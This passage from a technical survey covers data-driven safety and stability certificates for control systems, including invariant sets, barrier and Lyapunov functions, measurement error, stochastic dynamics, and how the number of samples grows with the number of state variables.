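Without a formula or a simulator for f, the next state at each sample must be measured on the machine. Researchers often call guarantees based on such data deterministic, meaning that they come with no violation probability or confidence level. They still depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and these assumptions change when the measurements contain errors or the dynamics are random.

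### One observed transition per sample

If the dynamics are unknown but deterministic, and sensors record states without error, one observed transition from xᵢ to xᵢ⁺ gives the exact value of q(xᵢ), which for the barrier condition is B(xᵢ⁺) − λB(xᵢ). Observing the same transition again would add nothing. The covering argument then applies unchanged if L is valid for the unknown dynamics.

Strong, Kashani and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data*, use such transitions to find an invariant set, a set that no trajectory leaves, without needing a barrier function. Let L_f be a Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop system. If xᵢ moves to xᵢ⁺, every state within r of xᵢ moves to a state within L_f·r of xᵢ⁺. So a union of balls of radius r around samples is invariant if, for each sample, the ball of radius L_f·r around its next state lies inside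 the union. The slack here is the distance, at least L_f·r, by which each next state must lie inside the set.

Their algorithm starts with all of X as the candidate set and divides it into square cells. It then treats each cell as follows:

1. It finds the sample nearest to the cell's centre. If the cell has half-width h and the sample is a distance s from the centre, the whole cell lies within h + s of the sample. Its next states therefore lie within L_f(h + s) of the sample's next state.
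2. If that ball lies inside the candidate set, the cell stays. If the ball lies entirely outside, the algorithm discards the cell.
3. If the ball lies partly inside, the algorithm halves the cell along every axis and examines the pieces. When the pieces would be smaller than a chosen minimum, it leaves the cell out.

Removing one cell can make others fail, so the algorithm repeats until nothing changes. The remaining cells form an invariant set.

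The samples can come from any source. A cell far from every sample has a large s, so its ball is large and the algorithm usually removes the cell. Sparse data can make the set that the algorithm finds small or empty but cannot make it wrong. With random samples, the confidence level therefore concerns only the size of the set.

The paper tests two systems with two state variables. The first is linear, on a square of side 1.25. The second is

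x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ − 0.7x₂²,  x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂³ + x₁x₂,

on the square from −1 to 1 in both variables. The table compares random samples with an earlier version of the algorithm that measures a transition at the centre of every cell.

| System | L_f | Random samples | Certified area | Samples at cell centres | Certified area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.8225 | 10,000 | 1.155 | 11,796 | 1.184 |
| Nonlinear | 5.728 | 10,000 | 3.286 | 2,178 | 3.467 |

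The area of 3.286 is the best result from ten random data sets. Random placement loosens the bound on the next state much more in the nonlinear system, because L_f multiplies the distance to the nearest sample. With 10,000 random samples on that square, this distance averages about 0.009. For a cell with half-width 0.01, the ball around the next state then has radius 0.11, compared with 0.057 when the sample is at the centre.

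Strong and colleagues also prove a bound on how many uniform random samples are needed to find a set of a given size. For the linear system, with a minimum half-width of 0.01 and 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 223,000 samples. It assumes that the algorithm has to divide all of X into the smallest cells. In the experiments, the algorithm usually found a non-empty set with far fewer samples.

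Both values of L_f in the table are safe. Differentiating the formulas gives constants of about 0.75 and 4.7 in the maximum norm. Someone with only the transitions could not make this comparison.

### A barrier function from the same data

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) construct a barrier function B from transitions. They connect the sampled states into triangles that fill X (simplices in higher dimensions) and choose a value of B at each sample. On each triangle, B interpolates linearly between its values at the corners, so it is a piecewise linear function, which a ReLU network can also represent.

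At each corner xⱼ of a triangle they require

B(xⱼ⁺) − λB(xⱼ) + b·L_f·c < 0,

where b bounds the steepness of B, c is the longest side of the triangle, and λ ≥ 0 can differ between triangles. Any state x in the triangle lies within c of every corner, so B(f(x)) ≤ B(xⱼ⁺) + b·L_f·c for each corner. Now write x as a weighted average of the corners and average the inequalities with the same weights. Since B is linear on the triangle, the average of the terms λB(xⱼ) is exactly λB(x), which gives B(f(x)) < λB(x). The composition rule would have required an extra slack of λ·b·c for the change in λB(x).

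Letting λ vary gives the method more freedom than a single λ would. Where B is positive, a large λ makes the condition easy to meet, because a state outside the certified set may move anywhere. Where B is negative, a λ near 0 requires little more than that the next state is also in the set. However, the condition contains the product of two unknowns, λ and B(xⱼ), so the optimisation is not convex. Strong and colleagues therefore solve a series of convex approximations, which first reduce the violations at the corners to zero and then enlarge the set where B ≤ 0.

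| System | Transitions | L_f | Rounds to a valid B | Further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 441 | 0.5837 | 34 | 9,966 |
| Nonlinear | 10,201 | 4.05 | 12 | 66 |
| Linear with a free input | 9,261 | 0.5837 (state), 1 (input) | 10 | 13 |

The first two systems are the same as before, with Lipschitz constants in the Euclidean norm. In the third, the data contain 21 inputs at each of 441 states, and the method chooses an input for each triangle. A round typically took between 1 and 110 seconds.

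For the nonlinear system, the certified set was larger than the largest disc (area about 2.55) that can be certified using the known formula and x₁² + x₂². For the linear system with an input, the certified set was close to the largest one that a model-based method could find. The method cannot certify a set if a state on its edge moves to another state on its edge, so it fails on the rotation discussed earlier.

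The theorem has a gap at the edge of the triangulation. B is a positive constant outside the triangles, so it can jump at the edge, and b bounds its steepness only inside. The proof therefore requires B to be positive at every state whose next state is outside the triangulation, but the data are enough to check this only at the corners.

The system with the narrow bump, which moves 0.5 to 1.2, shows the problem. In one dimension the triangles are intervals, so let the corners be the 400 grid points used earlier and the two endpoints. Every corner moves to a state between −1 and 1. The constant function B = −1 then passes with λ = ½, because b = 0 and the required slack is zero. It wrongly certifies the whole interval, even with the correct L_f of about 950. Setting B to its outside value along the whole edge of X removes the jump and repairs the proof, but the certified set can then no longer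 reach that edge.

### Measurement error adds to the slack

Strong and colleagues describe repeated experiments without noise as often unrealistic, but their own proof also treats every recorded transition as exact. Suppose that the measured next state yᵢ lies within η of the true one. If B has Lipschitz constant L_B, then B(f(xᵢ)) ≤ B(yᵢ) + L_B·η, so the check becomes

B(yᵢ) − λB(xᵢ) ≤ −Lε − L_B·η.

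The recorded starting state may also be wrong, by up to ξ. The state that the machine would reach from the recorded xᵢ then lies within η + L_f·ξ of yᵢ, and the required slack is

Lε + L_B(η + L_f·ξ).

The same correction works for the invariant-set algorithm if the radius of each ball grows from L_f(h + s) to L_f(h + s + ξ) + η.

Measurement errors can also make a valid certificate fail the check. The measured value of q can exceed the true value by up to L_B·η, and the check requires a measured slack of Lε + L_B·η. A certificate is therefore certain to pass only if its true slack is at least Lε + 2L_B·η at every sample.

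The worked example has L_V = 2, L = 3.6 and a smallest slack of 0.0145, and 200 samples were enough with exact values. If η = 0.002, the errors use up 0.008 of the slack. The remaining 0.0065 allows ε = 0.0018, which takes about 450 samples. When η is above about 0.0036, any grid may fail, however fine, because extra samples reduce only the term Lε. A better sensor or a tighter bound on the slope of V near the next states would help.

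Unlike a sensor error, a disturbance changes the machine's actual next state. Suppose it shifts each next state by at most w. A recorded transition includes one such shift, and the shift on the next visit may be in the opposite direction, so the two next states can differ by as much as 2w. The slack then has to include 2L_B·w for the condition to hold under every possible disturbance.

These corrections require a finite bound η on the error, and Gaussian errors have no such bound. Averaging repeated measurements makes large errors unlikely, but the certificate then holds only at some confidence level below 100%.

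### A statistical model of the dynamics

Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) use an error bound that depends on the state. They study reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. They split the dynamics into a known approximate model and an unknown error, and describe the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted next state μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u) for every state and input. The standard deviation is small near measured data and grows with distance from them.

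Their main assumption is that

‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖ ≤ βσ(x, u)

holds with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent, for all states and inputs and at every stage of data collection at once. Here β is a multiplier for the width of the error band and has nothing to do with the failure probability β of random sampling. With a Lyapunov function V and a controller π, the upper confidence bound on V at the next state is

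U(x) = V(μ(x, π(x))) + L_V·βσ(x, π(x)).

Their Theorem 2 requires U(x) < V(x) − Lτ at every grid point x in a level set of V, where τ is the covering radius. If this holds, then with the chosen probability V decreases at every state in the level set. The condition is the noise-adjusted check with η replaced by βσ(x, π(x)).

The model gives a prediction at every grid point, so the machine doesn't have to visit them. A finer grid needs more computation but no more measurements, and a few dozen measurements can support a check at thousands of states. The model must be right about the unvisited states. The analysis therefore assumes that the unknown error has a norm of at most a known number B_g in a space of functions that the designer fixes by choosing the model. A small B_g rules out narrow bumps, much as a small L_f does, and β increases with B_g. The 99 per cent figure accounts for measurement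 noise but not for a wrong B_g.

The same bound can be used to choose safe experiments. The condition is easier to satisfy when σ is small, so measurements are most useful where the model is least certain. But trying an unfamiliar input could make the system fail. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow an experiment only if the upper bound on V at the next state is below the level that defines the certified set. They then choose the allowed experiment with the widest error band. The method needs an initial controller that stabilises the system in at least a small region.

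They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The approximate model had too small a mass and no friction. The controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, and the Lyapunov function came from the controller's expected future cost. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

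In this experiment they fixed β = 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious for efficient learning. They acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than at all states together. For Gaussian errors, a band of two standard deviations has up to about a 5 per cent chance of failing at a given state, so on a grid of 10,000 states it could fail at several hundred on average. Errors at neighbouring states are similar, so the failures would tend to cluster.

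Many of these failures would be harmless, because V may decrease by more than the check requires. But after every new measurement, the algorithm looks for the largest level set that passes, which favours regions where the model's predictions are too optimistic. Theorem 2 therefore does not cover the pendulum result. The evidence for that region is the comparison with the true dynamics, which is possible only in simulation.

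They also used local Lipschitz constants of V instead of a global one, and correctly state that this does not affect the guarantee. A local constant has to be valid wherever the proof uses it. For V(x) this is the whole grid cell, and for V at the next state it is the whole region the cell can reach, including the error band around the prediction. Their V is linear on each piece of a triangulation, so it is enough to use the slope of the steepest piece that these regions touch.

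### Expected values when the dynamics are random

Now suppose that the next state is f(x, ω), where the disturbance ω is drawn afresh at every step from a known distribution. A perfect model still gives only a distribution of next states, so the certificate condition concerns an average. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* uses a function V ≥ 0 that satisfies

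E[V(f(x, ω))] ≤ V(x) − a

at every state outside a target set, for some fixed a > 0. E is the average over ω, and the paper calls such a function a ranking supermartingale. Each step lowers the average of V by at least a times the probability that the system has not yet reached the target. Since V cannot become negative, the system reaches the target with probability 1, after at most V(x₀)/a steps on average. If V(x₀) = 5 and a = 0.1, the average is at most 50 steps, and the probability that the system needs 1,000 steps or more is at most 5 per cent.

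The covering argument carries over to averages, because the bound on how much V at the next state can change within a cell is the same for every disturbance. The check at each grid point is therefore

E[V(f(x, ω))] < V(x) − Lτ,

with the same L as without randomness. When every grid point passes, the smallest amount left over can serve as a.

For a neural network V, the average has no formula, and averaging over many simulated disturbances is not a proof. If V rises by 10,000 in one case out of 10,000, this adds 1 to the true average, but 1,000 simulated steps have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If V varies by at most a known amount, a statistical inequality can bound the error. Suppose V has a range of 1 and the check needs an accuracy of 0.01 at about 100,000 grid points at once. For an overall failure probability of one in a million, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 127,000 simulated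 disturbances per grid point, and the guarantee is still only probabilistic.

The paper instead divides the possible disturbances into cells N₁, …, N_k and uses

E[V(f(x, ω))] ≤ P(N₁)·max₁ + … + P(N_k)·max_k,

where P(Nᵢ) is the probability of a cell and maxᵢ is an upper bound on V(f(x, ω)) for ω in that cell. Interval arithmetic supplies maxᵢ. It turns the cell into a box of possible next states and propagates the box through the network, as in the bound propagation described earlier. The result is certain up to rounding error.

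For example, let the next state be x/2 + ω with ω uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and let V(x) = x². At x = 0.5, V is 0.25 and the true average of V at the next state is 0.0658.

| Cells for ω | Upper bound on the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1225 |
| 10 | 0.0709 |
| 100 | 0.0663 |

A single cell gives the worst case over all disturbances. The excess shrinks in proportion to cell width, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of independent disturbances.

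The paper's formula gives every cell the weight of the largest one. If the cells have unequal probabilities, the result is an upper bound only when V is non-negative. The verifier does not check this, and it adds a constant to make V non-negative only after the calculation. It should add the constant first.

The method writes each unbounded disturbance as a function of a uniform variable between 0 and 1, so that finitely many cells cover all its possible values. The outermost cells still contain arbitrarily large disturbances, so the bound there relies on the assumption that the next state always stays in the bounded set X.

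Both benchmarks have two state variables, a neural controller and a random disturbance with a triangular distribution on each variable. The state space is |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and the target is |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.2. The last column gives the estimated size of a square grid with the stated covering radius.

| System | Rounds of training and checking | Covering radius τ | Total time | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
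| Linear, with limited input | 4 | 0.002 | 559 seconds | about 105,000 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.01 | 176 seconds | about 4,200 |

In both cases the verifier accepted a certificate, which proves that the system reaches the target region with probability 1 from every state in X. The paper also compared the interval bounds with averages over 1,000 simulated steps at 100 random pendulum states, and a modest number of cells was enough for tight bounds.

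Stability also requires the system to remain in the target region after reaching it. The paper assumes this, and that no disturbance can carry the system out of X. An engineer could check both assumptions with a covering argument that uses the worst disturbance at each grid point. For the target region, the next state from every grid point would have to lie inside the region by a margin of at least the covering radius times the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop.

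## The number of samples and the number of state variables

Most systems that researchers have certified with covering arguments have two state variables. A drone has twelve: three coordinates for its position, three angles, and the rates at which these six change. The covering argument is also valid for twelve variables, but it needs far more samples.

### Counting the samples in a cube

Let the domain be the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, in which each of the n state variables runs from −1 to 1, and measure distance in the maximum norm. One sample covers a cell of side 2ε. Each axis has length 2, so 1/ε cells fit along it (rounded up if necessary), and the whole cube takes

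N = (1/ε)ⁿ

samples. No other arrangement needs fewer, because the cube has volume 2ⁿ and a sample covers a volume of at most (2ε)ⁿ. The table uses ε = 0.01.

| State variables n | Samples | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | about 32 million years |

A thousand such computers would still take 32,000 years for the twelve variables.

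Slack δ allows ε = δ/L, so the number of samples is (L/δ)ⁿ for n state variables. Halving L divides this number by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two variables, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve. A loose constant therefore increases the number of samples by a larger factor when there are more variables. For the two-variable pendulum, using the looser of the two constants multiplied the number of samples by 110. The same ratio between the constants would multiply it by 1.3 million with six variables and by 1.7 trillion with twelve.

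*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) derives a sufficient number of samples for the Euclidean norm. Its certificates are contraction metrics, which prove that neighbouring trajectories converge. On the cube [−B, B]ⁿ, with grid points on the faces as well as inside, 1 + B√n·L/s points per axis are enough, where s is the smallest slack on the domain. With B = 1 and L/s = 100, this is 143 points per axis for two variables. For six variables it is 246 per axis, or 2.2 × 10¹⁴ in total.

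### A lower bound for every sound method

A cleverer proof cannot reduce the count if all it has is L and the values of q at the samples. Suppose that q(xᵢ) = −δ at every sample, and consider the function

g(x) = minᵢ (−δ + L‖x − xᵢ‖).

Each function in the minimum has Lipschitz constant L, so g does too. At a sample xⱼ, the term with i = j equals −δ and the other terms are at least −δ, so g(xⱼ) = −δ. The data are therefore the same for g and q. At any state farther than δ/L from every sample, every term is positive, so g is positive.

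If such a state exists, a method that accepts the certificate on these data would also accept it when the true condition function is g, for which the certificate is false. A sound method can therefore accept only if the samples cover the domain with radius δ/L. On the cube in the maximum norm, that takes at least (L/δ)ⁿ samples, which is the number the covering argument uses when L/δ is a whole number.

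Choosing each sample after seeing the earlier results does not help, because if every result is −δ, the method makes the same choices whether the function is q or g.

Random sampling does not remove the need for so many samples, even if the method may accept a false certificate 1 per cent of the time. With six variables and δ/L = 0.01, the cube can be divided into 99⁶ cells, about 9.4 × 10¹¹, each with half-width 1/99, slightly more than 0.01. Let q be −δ everywhere except in one cell, where it rises with slope L to a small positive peak at the centre. N samples can reach at most N cells, so some cell has a probability of at least 1 − N/99⁶ of containing no sample. If the peak is in that cell, a method that accepts whenever every sampled value is −δ accepts a false certificate with at least that probability. To keep this probability to 1 per cent, N must be at least 99 per cent of the number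 of cells.

Optimisation theorists study the equivalent problem of finding the largest value of an unknown function from evaluations and proving how far off the answer can be. *Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2023) proves a lower bound on the evaluation cost of every certified algorithm, meaning one whose error bounds must be valid for any function with Lipschitz constant L. The lower bound contains a constant that can be as small as 1/65ⁿ, so for six variables the bound may be far below the real cost. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) divides the domain into layers according to how far the function is below its maximum. In a layer that is ε_k below, it counts how many points fit at least ε_k/L apart.

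This layered count is much smaller than (L/δ)ⁿ if q is close to its maximum only on a small part of the domain, so refining the grid locally can save samples. The function g is the worst case because all its sampled values are equally close to zero.

### Knowledge that reduces the count

The lower bound assumes that the engineer knows only q's values and a single L. Separate bounds D_k on how fast q changes along each state variable can reduce the number of samples. Preciado shows that a cell with half-width r_k along variable k then needs slack D₁r₁ + … + Dₙrₙ. The cells are largest when every variable uses the same share of the slack, so r_k = δ/(nD_k). Suppose there are six variables, with D₁ = 10 and D_k = 1 for the other five, and δ = 0.1. Cubic cells would take 150⁶, or about 1.1 × 10¹³, samples. Cells that are narrower along the first variable take 600 × 60⁵, or about 4.7 × 10¹¹, which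 is 24 times fewer. If q does not depend on a variable, one cell along that axis is enough.

A bound on the second derivative saves more samples. Suppose the slope of q along any straight line changes at a rate of at most M₂, and let x* be the state where q is largest. If x* is inside the cube, the slope of q is zero there, so q is at least q(x*) − M₂ε²/2 at any sample within Euclidean distance ε of x*. Therefore, if every sample has slack M₂ε²/2, q(x*) cannot be positive. If x* is on a face, the same argument works along the face, provided the grid has points on every face, edge and corner. With δ = 0.01 and M₂ = 2, ε can be 0.1, whereas a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows only 0.01. For six variables the grid shrinks from 246⁶ points to 26⁶, or about 310 million. The number of points still grows exponentially with n, but the exponent of 1/δ falls from n to n/2.

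*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses only barrier functions that are sums of finitely many sine and cosine waves. The highest frequency determines how dense a lattice of points must be to bound the function between them. The bound needs no Lipschitz constant, but the lattice still needs a minimum number of points along each axis, so the total number of points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

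If the system is known to be linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With n state variables and m inputs, n + m error-free transitions from linearly independent state-input pairs determine A and B. Samari and colleagues describe methods that use this fact to construct certificates from one sufficiently varied run of the system. For twelve state variables and four inputs, 16 transitions can be enough, compared with 10²⁴ samples for the grid. This reduction depends on the assumption of linearity, which finitely many transitions cannot prove, just as they cannot prove a Lipschitz constant.

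Networks of weakly connected machines offer another saving. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) builds a separate grid for each agent, such as one vehicle in a convoy. The grid covers the agent's own state, the states of the neighbours that affect it, and any disturbance. If neighbours react with a delay, it also has to cover past states. The number of gridded variables is

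(τ + 1) × (state variables of the agent and its neighbours) + (disturbance variables),

where τ is the longest delay in time steps.

Consider ten vehicles with two state variables each, where each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead and there is one disturbance variable. Without a delay, each vehicle's grid has five variables. At 100 points per axis, the ten grids have 10¹¹ points in total, while a joint grid over all twenty state variables would have 10⁴⁰. With a delay of two steps, each vehicle's grid has 13 variables and 10²⁶ points. Separate grids therefore help only when each agent has few neighbours and delays are short. One must also prove that the separate certificates together guarantee the behaviour of the whole network.

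*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that, in the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the width of the network for exact solvers and with the number of state variables for a grid. A solver can therefore be the better choice for a small network with many inputs, and a grid for a large network with two or three inputs.

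### What a scenario program offers for fewer samples

A scenario program, which fits a certificate to random samples by convex optimisation, needs a number of samples that does not depend directly on the number of state variables. Samari and colleagues give a simple sufficient count:

N ≥ (2/ε₁)(ln(1/ε₂) + v + 1),

where ε₁ is the violation probability, 1 − ε₂ is the confidence, and v is the number of coefficients that the program adjusts.

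Let B be a quadratic barrier function of six variables, which has 28 coefficients: one constant, six linear and 21 quadratic. For a violation probability of 1 per cent and a confidence of 99.9999 per cent, the formula gives

200 × (13.8 + 28 + 1) ≈ 8,564 samples,

compared with 10¹² for the grid. A quadratic function of twelve variables has 91 coefficients and needs 21,164 samples, compared with 10²⁴. The number of state variables affects the count only through v.

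With the smaller number of samples, if the program finds a certificate whose condition holds at every sample, then with confidence 99.9999 per cent the condition holds at a newly drawn state with probability at least 99 per cent. The formula does not limit the size or location of the violations. In twelve dimensions, a cube with sides of 1.36 spans 68 per cent of the domain's width along every axis but fills only 1 per cent of its volume, so the condition could be false throughout such a cube without contradicting the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to single states, so it does not bound the share of trajectories that are safe.

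If a Lipschitz constant is used to remove the violation probability, the number of samples again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With six variables and a radius of 0.01, the ball around a corner of the cube has probability (0.01/2)⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Using that as ε₁ in the same formula gives about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ samples, 5,500 times as many as the grid. Mulagaleti and Del Prete acknowledge that the number of random samples for their barrier certifier also grows exponentially.

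*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses random samples to bound the worst violation of the condition V̇ + αV ≤ 0, where V̇ is the rate of change of the Lyapunov function V and α > 0 is fixed. It averages the positive part of V̇ + αV over the samples, then uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the largest value between them. With N samples and n state variables, the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(n+2)). For six variables, halving the bound takes 256 times as many samples, while halving the radius of a grid takes 64 times as many. The bound stays above zero for every N because the average ignores slack at samples that satisfy the condition, so V is guaranteed to decrease only at states where αV exceeds the bound.

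### Sizes reached in 2025 and 2026

When the engineer knows the model, a sample is one evaluation of a formula. Preciado's experiments with contraction metrics have up to three state variables. Those of Casablanca and colleagues also have up to three, in a test where a car controlled by a neural network overtakes another vehicle. They first estimate the dynamics from observed transitions (1,000 in their two-variable tests), then check the barrier conditions for the estimate on a lattice, which requires no further runs of the system.

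In *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) work directly from simulated data and compare their trajectory method with that of Nejati and colleagues on a model of an electric motor.

| Method | State variables | Points or data | Time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casablanca and colleagues | 2 | 330² = 108,900 lattice points | 3 to 5 minutes | Safe for 5 steps with probability at least 52 or 63 per cent, for the estimated dynamics |
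| Casablanca and colleagues | 3 | 70³ = 343,000 lattice points | 94 minutes | The same, with probability at least 54 per cent |
| Strong and colleagues | 2 | 10,201 transitions | 78 rounds, each typically 1 to 110 seconds | Safe set, given L_f |
| Nejati and colleagues, as run by Rickard and colleagues | 2 | 257,149 transitions | 307 seconds | All states, with 99 per cent confidence, given L |
| Rickard and colleagues | 2 | 1,000 trajectories | 1.4 seconds | Violation probability 1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence |
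| Rickard and colleagues | 4 | 1,000 trajectories | not reported | Violation probability 2.0 per cent, with 99.999 per cent confidence |
| Rickard and colleagues | 8 | 1,000 trajectories | 0.27 seconds | Violation probability 1.9 per cent, with 99.999 per cent confidence |

The guarantees of Casablanca and colleagues are conservative. Simulations from selected starting states estimate the true probability of safety at about 95 to 100 per cent.

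Strong and colleagues' method is also harder to use in higher dimensions because it has to divide the domain into simplices. They report that the usual way of doing this becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although recent algorithms can handle up to 17. The division also creates many constraints. One standard division cuts a six-dimensional cube into 720 simplices, so a grid with ten cells along each axis has 720 million. Each round of the optimisation needs seven matrix constraints per simplex, or about five billion in total.

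With four state variables, even the 10¹⁹ transitions mentioned earlier would give the method of Nejati and colleagues a confidence of only about 10⁻³⁰, which is useless. Evaluating that many transitions at a billion per second would take more than 300 years.

The result for eight variables is weaker than it looks. Rickard and colleagues check the sign of the certificate on the initial and unsafe sets at a finite number of generated points, which they describe as dense enough. They give no covering argument, and ten points per axis would already mean 100 million points for each set. They also show that the certificate adds little to the statistical claim, because observing that all 1,000 trajectories were safe is enough to bound the probability of an unsafe trajectory at 1.8 per cent. The eight-variable system is also linear, so anyone who knew this could determine it from eight error-free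 transitions.

None of the counts in the table comes from a physical machine. On hardware, each sampled transition requires putting the machine into a chosen state, running it for one step and recording the result. If this takes ten seconds, the 10,000 samples of the two-variable grid with ε = 0.01 take 28 hours, and the 257,149 transitions take 30 days. The four-variable grid would take about 32 years. Some runs also have to start close to the unsafe states, where a false certificate could lead to damage. Samari and colleagues conclude that scenario and Lipschitz methods are suited mainly to simulators, where repeated runs from chosen states are feasible.

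## Fewer samples through local refinement and bounds on whole cells

The state with the least slack determines the spacing of a uniform grid. In the one-dimensional worked example with V(x) = x² and excluded radius 0.02, the slack is smallest at |x| = 0.02, where it is 0.000144, so the grid needs about 24,500 cells. Half of them lie beyond |x| = 0.51, where the slack is at least 0.097, more than 600 times what the check requires.

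### Splitting only the undecided cells

Dawson and colleagues mention adaptive grids as an alternative to fixed ones. An adaptive check starts with a few large cells and treats each as follows:

1. Let c be the centre of the cell and ε_c the distance from c to the farthest state in the cell. Find a Lipschitz constant L_c that is valid on this cell.
2. If q(c) ≤ −L_c·ε_c, accept the cell.
3. If q(c) > 0, stop. The state c violates the condition.
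4. Otherwise, split the cell and treat the pieces in the same way.

When no cells remain to be checked, the accepted cells cover X. The covering argument proves the condition on each accepted cell separately.

Suppose first that only the global constant 3.6 is available. At a distance |c| from the equilibrium the slack is about 0.36c², so a cell centred there can have a half-width of up to about 0.36c²/3.6 = c²/10. If every cell had the largest allowed width, covering one side from 0.02 to 1 would take about 5 × (1/0.02 − 1) = 245 cells, or about 490 for both sides. Halving usually makes cells narrower than the largest allowed width, so the algorithm ends with roughly 700 cells. It also evaluates q once in every cell it splits, for a total of about 1,400 evaluations.

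Local constants save more. On a cell whose outer edge is at |x| = b, the slope of V is at most 2b, and the slope of V(f(x)) is at most 1.6b × 0.8 = 1.28b. Adding them gives L_c = 3.28b, and 40 cells are enough. The exact local constant is the steepness of q at the outer edge, because q gets steeper as |x| grows. With this constant, six cells cover the positive side:

| Cell | Slack at the centre | Local constant | Slack needed |
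|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 1 | 0.2250 | 0.912 | 0.2189 |
| 0.26 to 0.52 | 0.0560 | 0.404 | 0.0525 |
| 0.13 to 0.26 | 0.01377 | 0.191 | 0.01241 |
| 0.065 to 0.13 | 0.00343 | 0.0941 | 0.00306 |
| 0.0325 to 0.065 | 0.000856 | 0.0469 | 0.000761 |
| 0.02 to 0.0325 | 0.000248 | 0.0234 | 0.000146 |

The mirror images of these cells cover the negative side, so 12 cells replace 24,500. The halving algorithm starts from one cell on each side, evaluates q at 30 states and accepts 16 cells.

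Near the equilibrium, the slack shrinks in proportion to x² and the local Lipschitz constant in proportion to |x|, so the permitted cell width is a fixed fraction of |x|. Each cell reaches about half as far from the origin as the one outside it. With an excluded radius of 0.002, 18 cells are enough, compared with 2,495,000 on the uniform grid.

How a cell is split also matters when there are more state variables. Halving a twelve-dimensional cell along every axis produces 4,096 pieces, compared with two if it is halved along only one. With a separate bound on the slope along each variable, a natural choice is to halve the cell along the axis that contributes most to the required slack.

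### Sampling by level

The splitting algorithm discovers where the slack is large by testing cells. For barrier functions, Mulagaleti and Del Prete calculate in advance how dense the samples must be. They write h for the barrier function, with h ≤ 0 on the certified set, and 1 − α for the factor λ. Their samples x̄ satisfy

h(f(x̄)) ≤ (1 − α)h(x̄) − δ,

where δ is the slack and α is a number between 0 and 1. They want to prove the weaker condition h(f(x)) ≤ (1 − ᾱ)h(x) at every state, for some ᾱ between α and 1.

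They divide the certified set into bands according to the value of h. Take a band on which h is at most γ, where γ ≤ 0, and suppose that every state x in the band lies within ε of a sample x̄ in the same band. Let L_h and L_f be Lipschitz constants of h and of the closed-loop system. Moving from x̄ to x raises h at the next state by at most L_h·L_f·ε and lowers h at the current state by at most L_h·ε. Therefore

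h(f(x)) − (1 − ᾱ)h(x) ≤ h(f(x̄)) − (1 − ᾱ)h(x̄) + (L_h·L_f + (1 − ᾱ)L_h)ε
≤ (ᾱ − α)h(x̄) − δ + (L_h·L_f + (1 − ᾱ)L_h)ε.

The last step uses the condition at the sample. Since h(x̄) ≤ γ ≤ 0, the term (ᾱ − α)h(x̄) is at most −(ᾱ − α)|γ|. The whole expression is then at most zero if

ε ≤ (δ + (ᾱ − α)|γ|) / (L_h·L_f + (1 − ᾱ)L_h).

The numerator is the slack of the weaker condition, which equals δ at the edge of the certified set, where γ = 0, and grows with |γ| towards the interior. A state deep inside the set can move far outwards in one step without leaving, so an error in predicting its next state does less harm. This effect is strongest when ᾱ = 1, where the condition requires only that the next state is in the set, and disappears when ᾱ = α, where every band needs the same density.

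The test of this rule used a system with two state variables, a neural barrier function with two layers of ten units, and a controller that solves an optimisation problem at each state. The constants were δ = 0.01, α = 0.2, L_h = 1.6854 and L_f = 1.4325, and the lowest value of h was −1.003. For ᾱ = 0.4, the formula allows a radius of about 0.042 in the innermost band and 0.0034 in the outermost one. In two dimensions, the outermost band therefore needs about 150 times as many samples per unit area as the innermost one.

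| ᾱ | Samples with one band | Bands | Samples with several bands | Time with several bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 15.1 seconds |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 9.7 seconds |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 5.7 seconds |

The bands reduce the number of samples by factors of about 10, 16 and 19. These counts do not prove that the barrier function is valid, because the value of L_f came from sampled pairs of states and may be too small.

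Mulagaleti and Del Prete choose the edges of the bands with a recurrence. It uses the highest value of h in one band to calculate a bound on h one step later, and this bound becomes the top of the next band. The sequence converges to a level slightly below zero (−0.0086 for ᾱ = 0.4). States below that level never rise above it, so the check can stop there. These edges always needed fewer samples than evenly spaced ones, but the designer cannot choose the number of bands.

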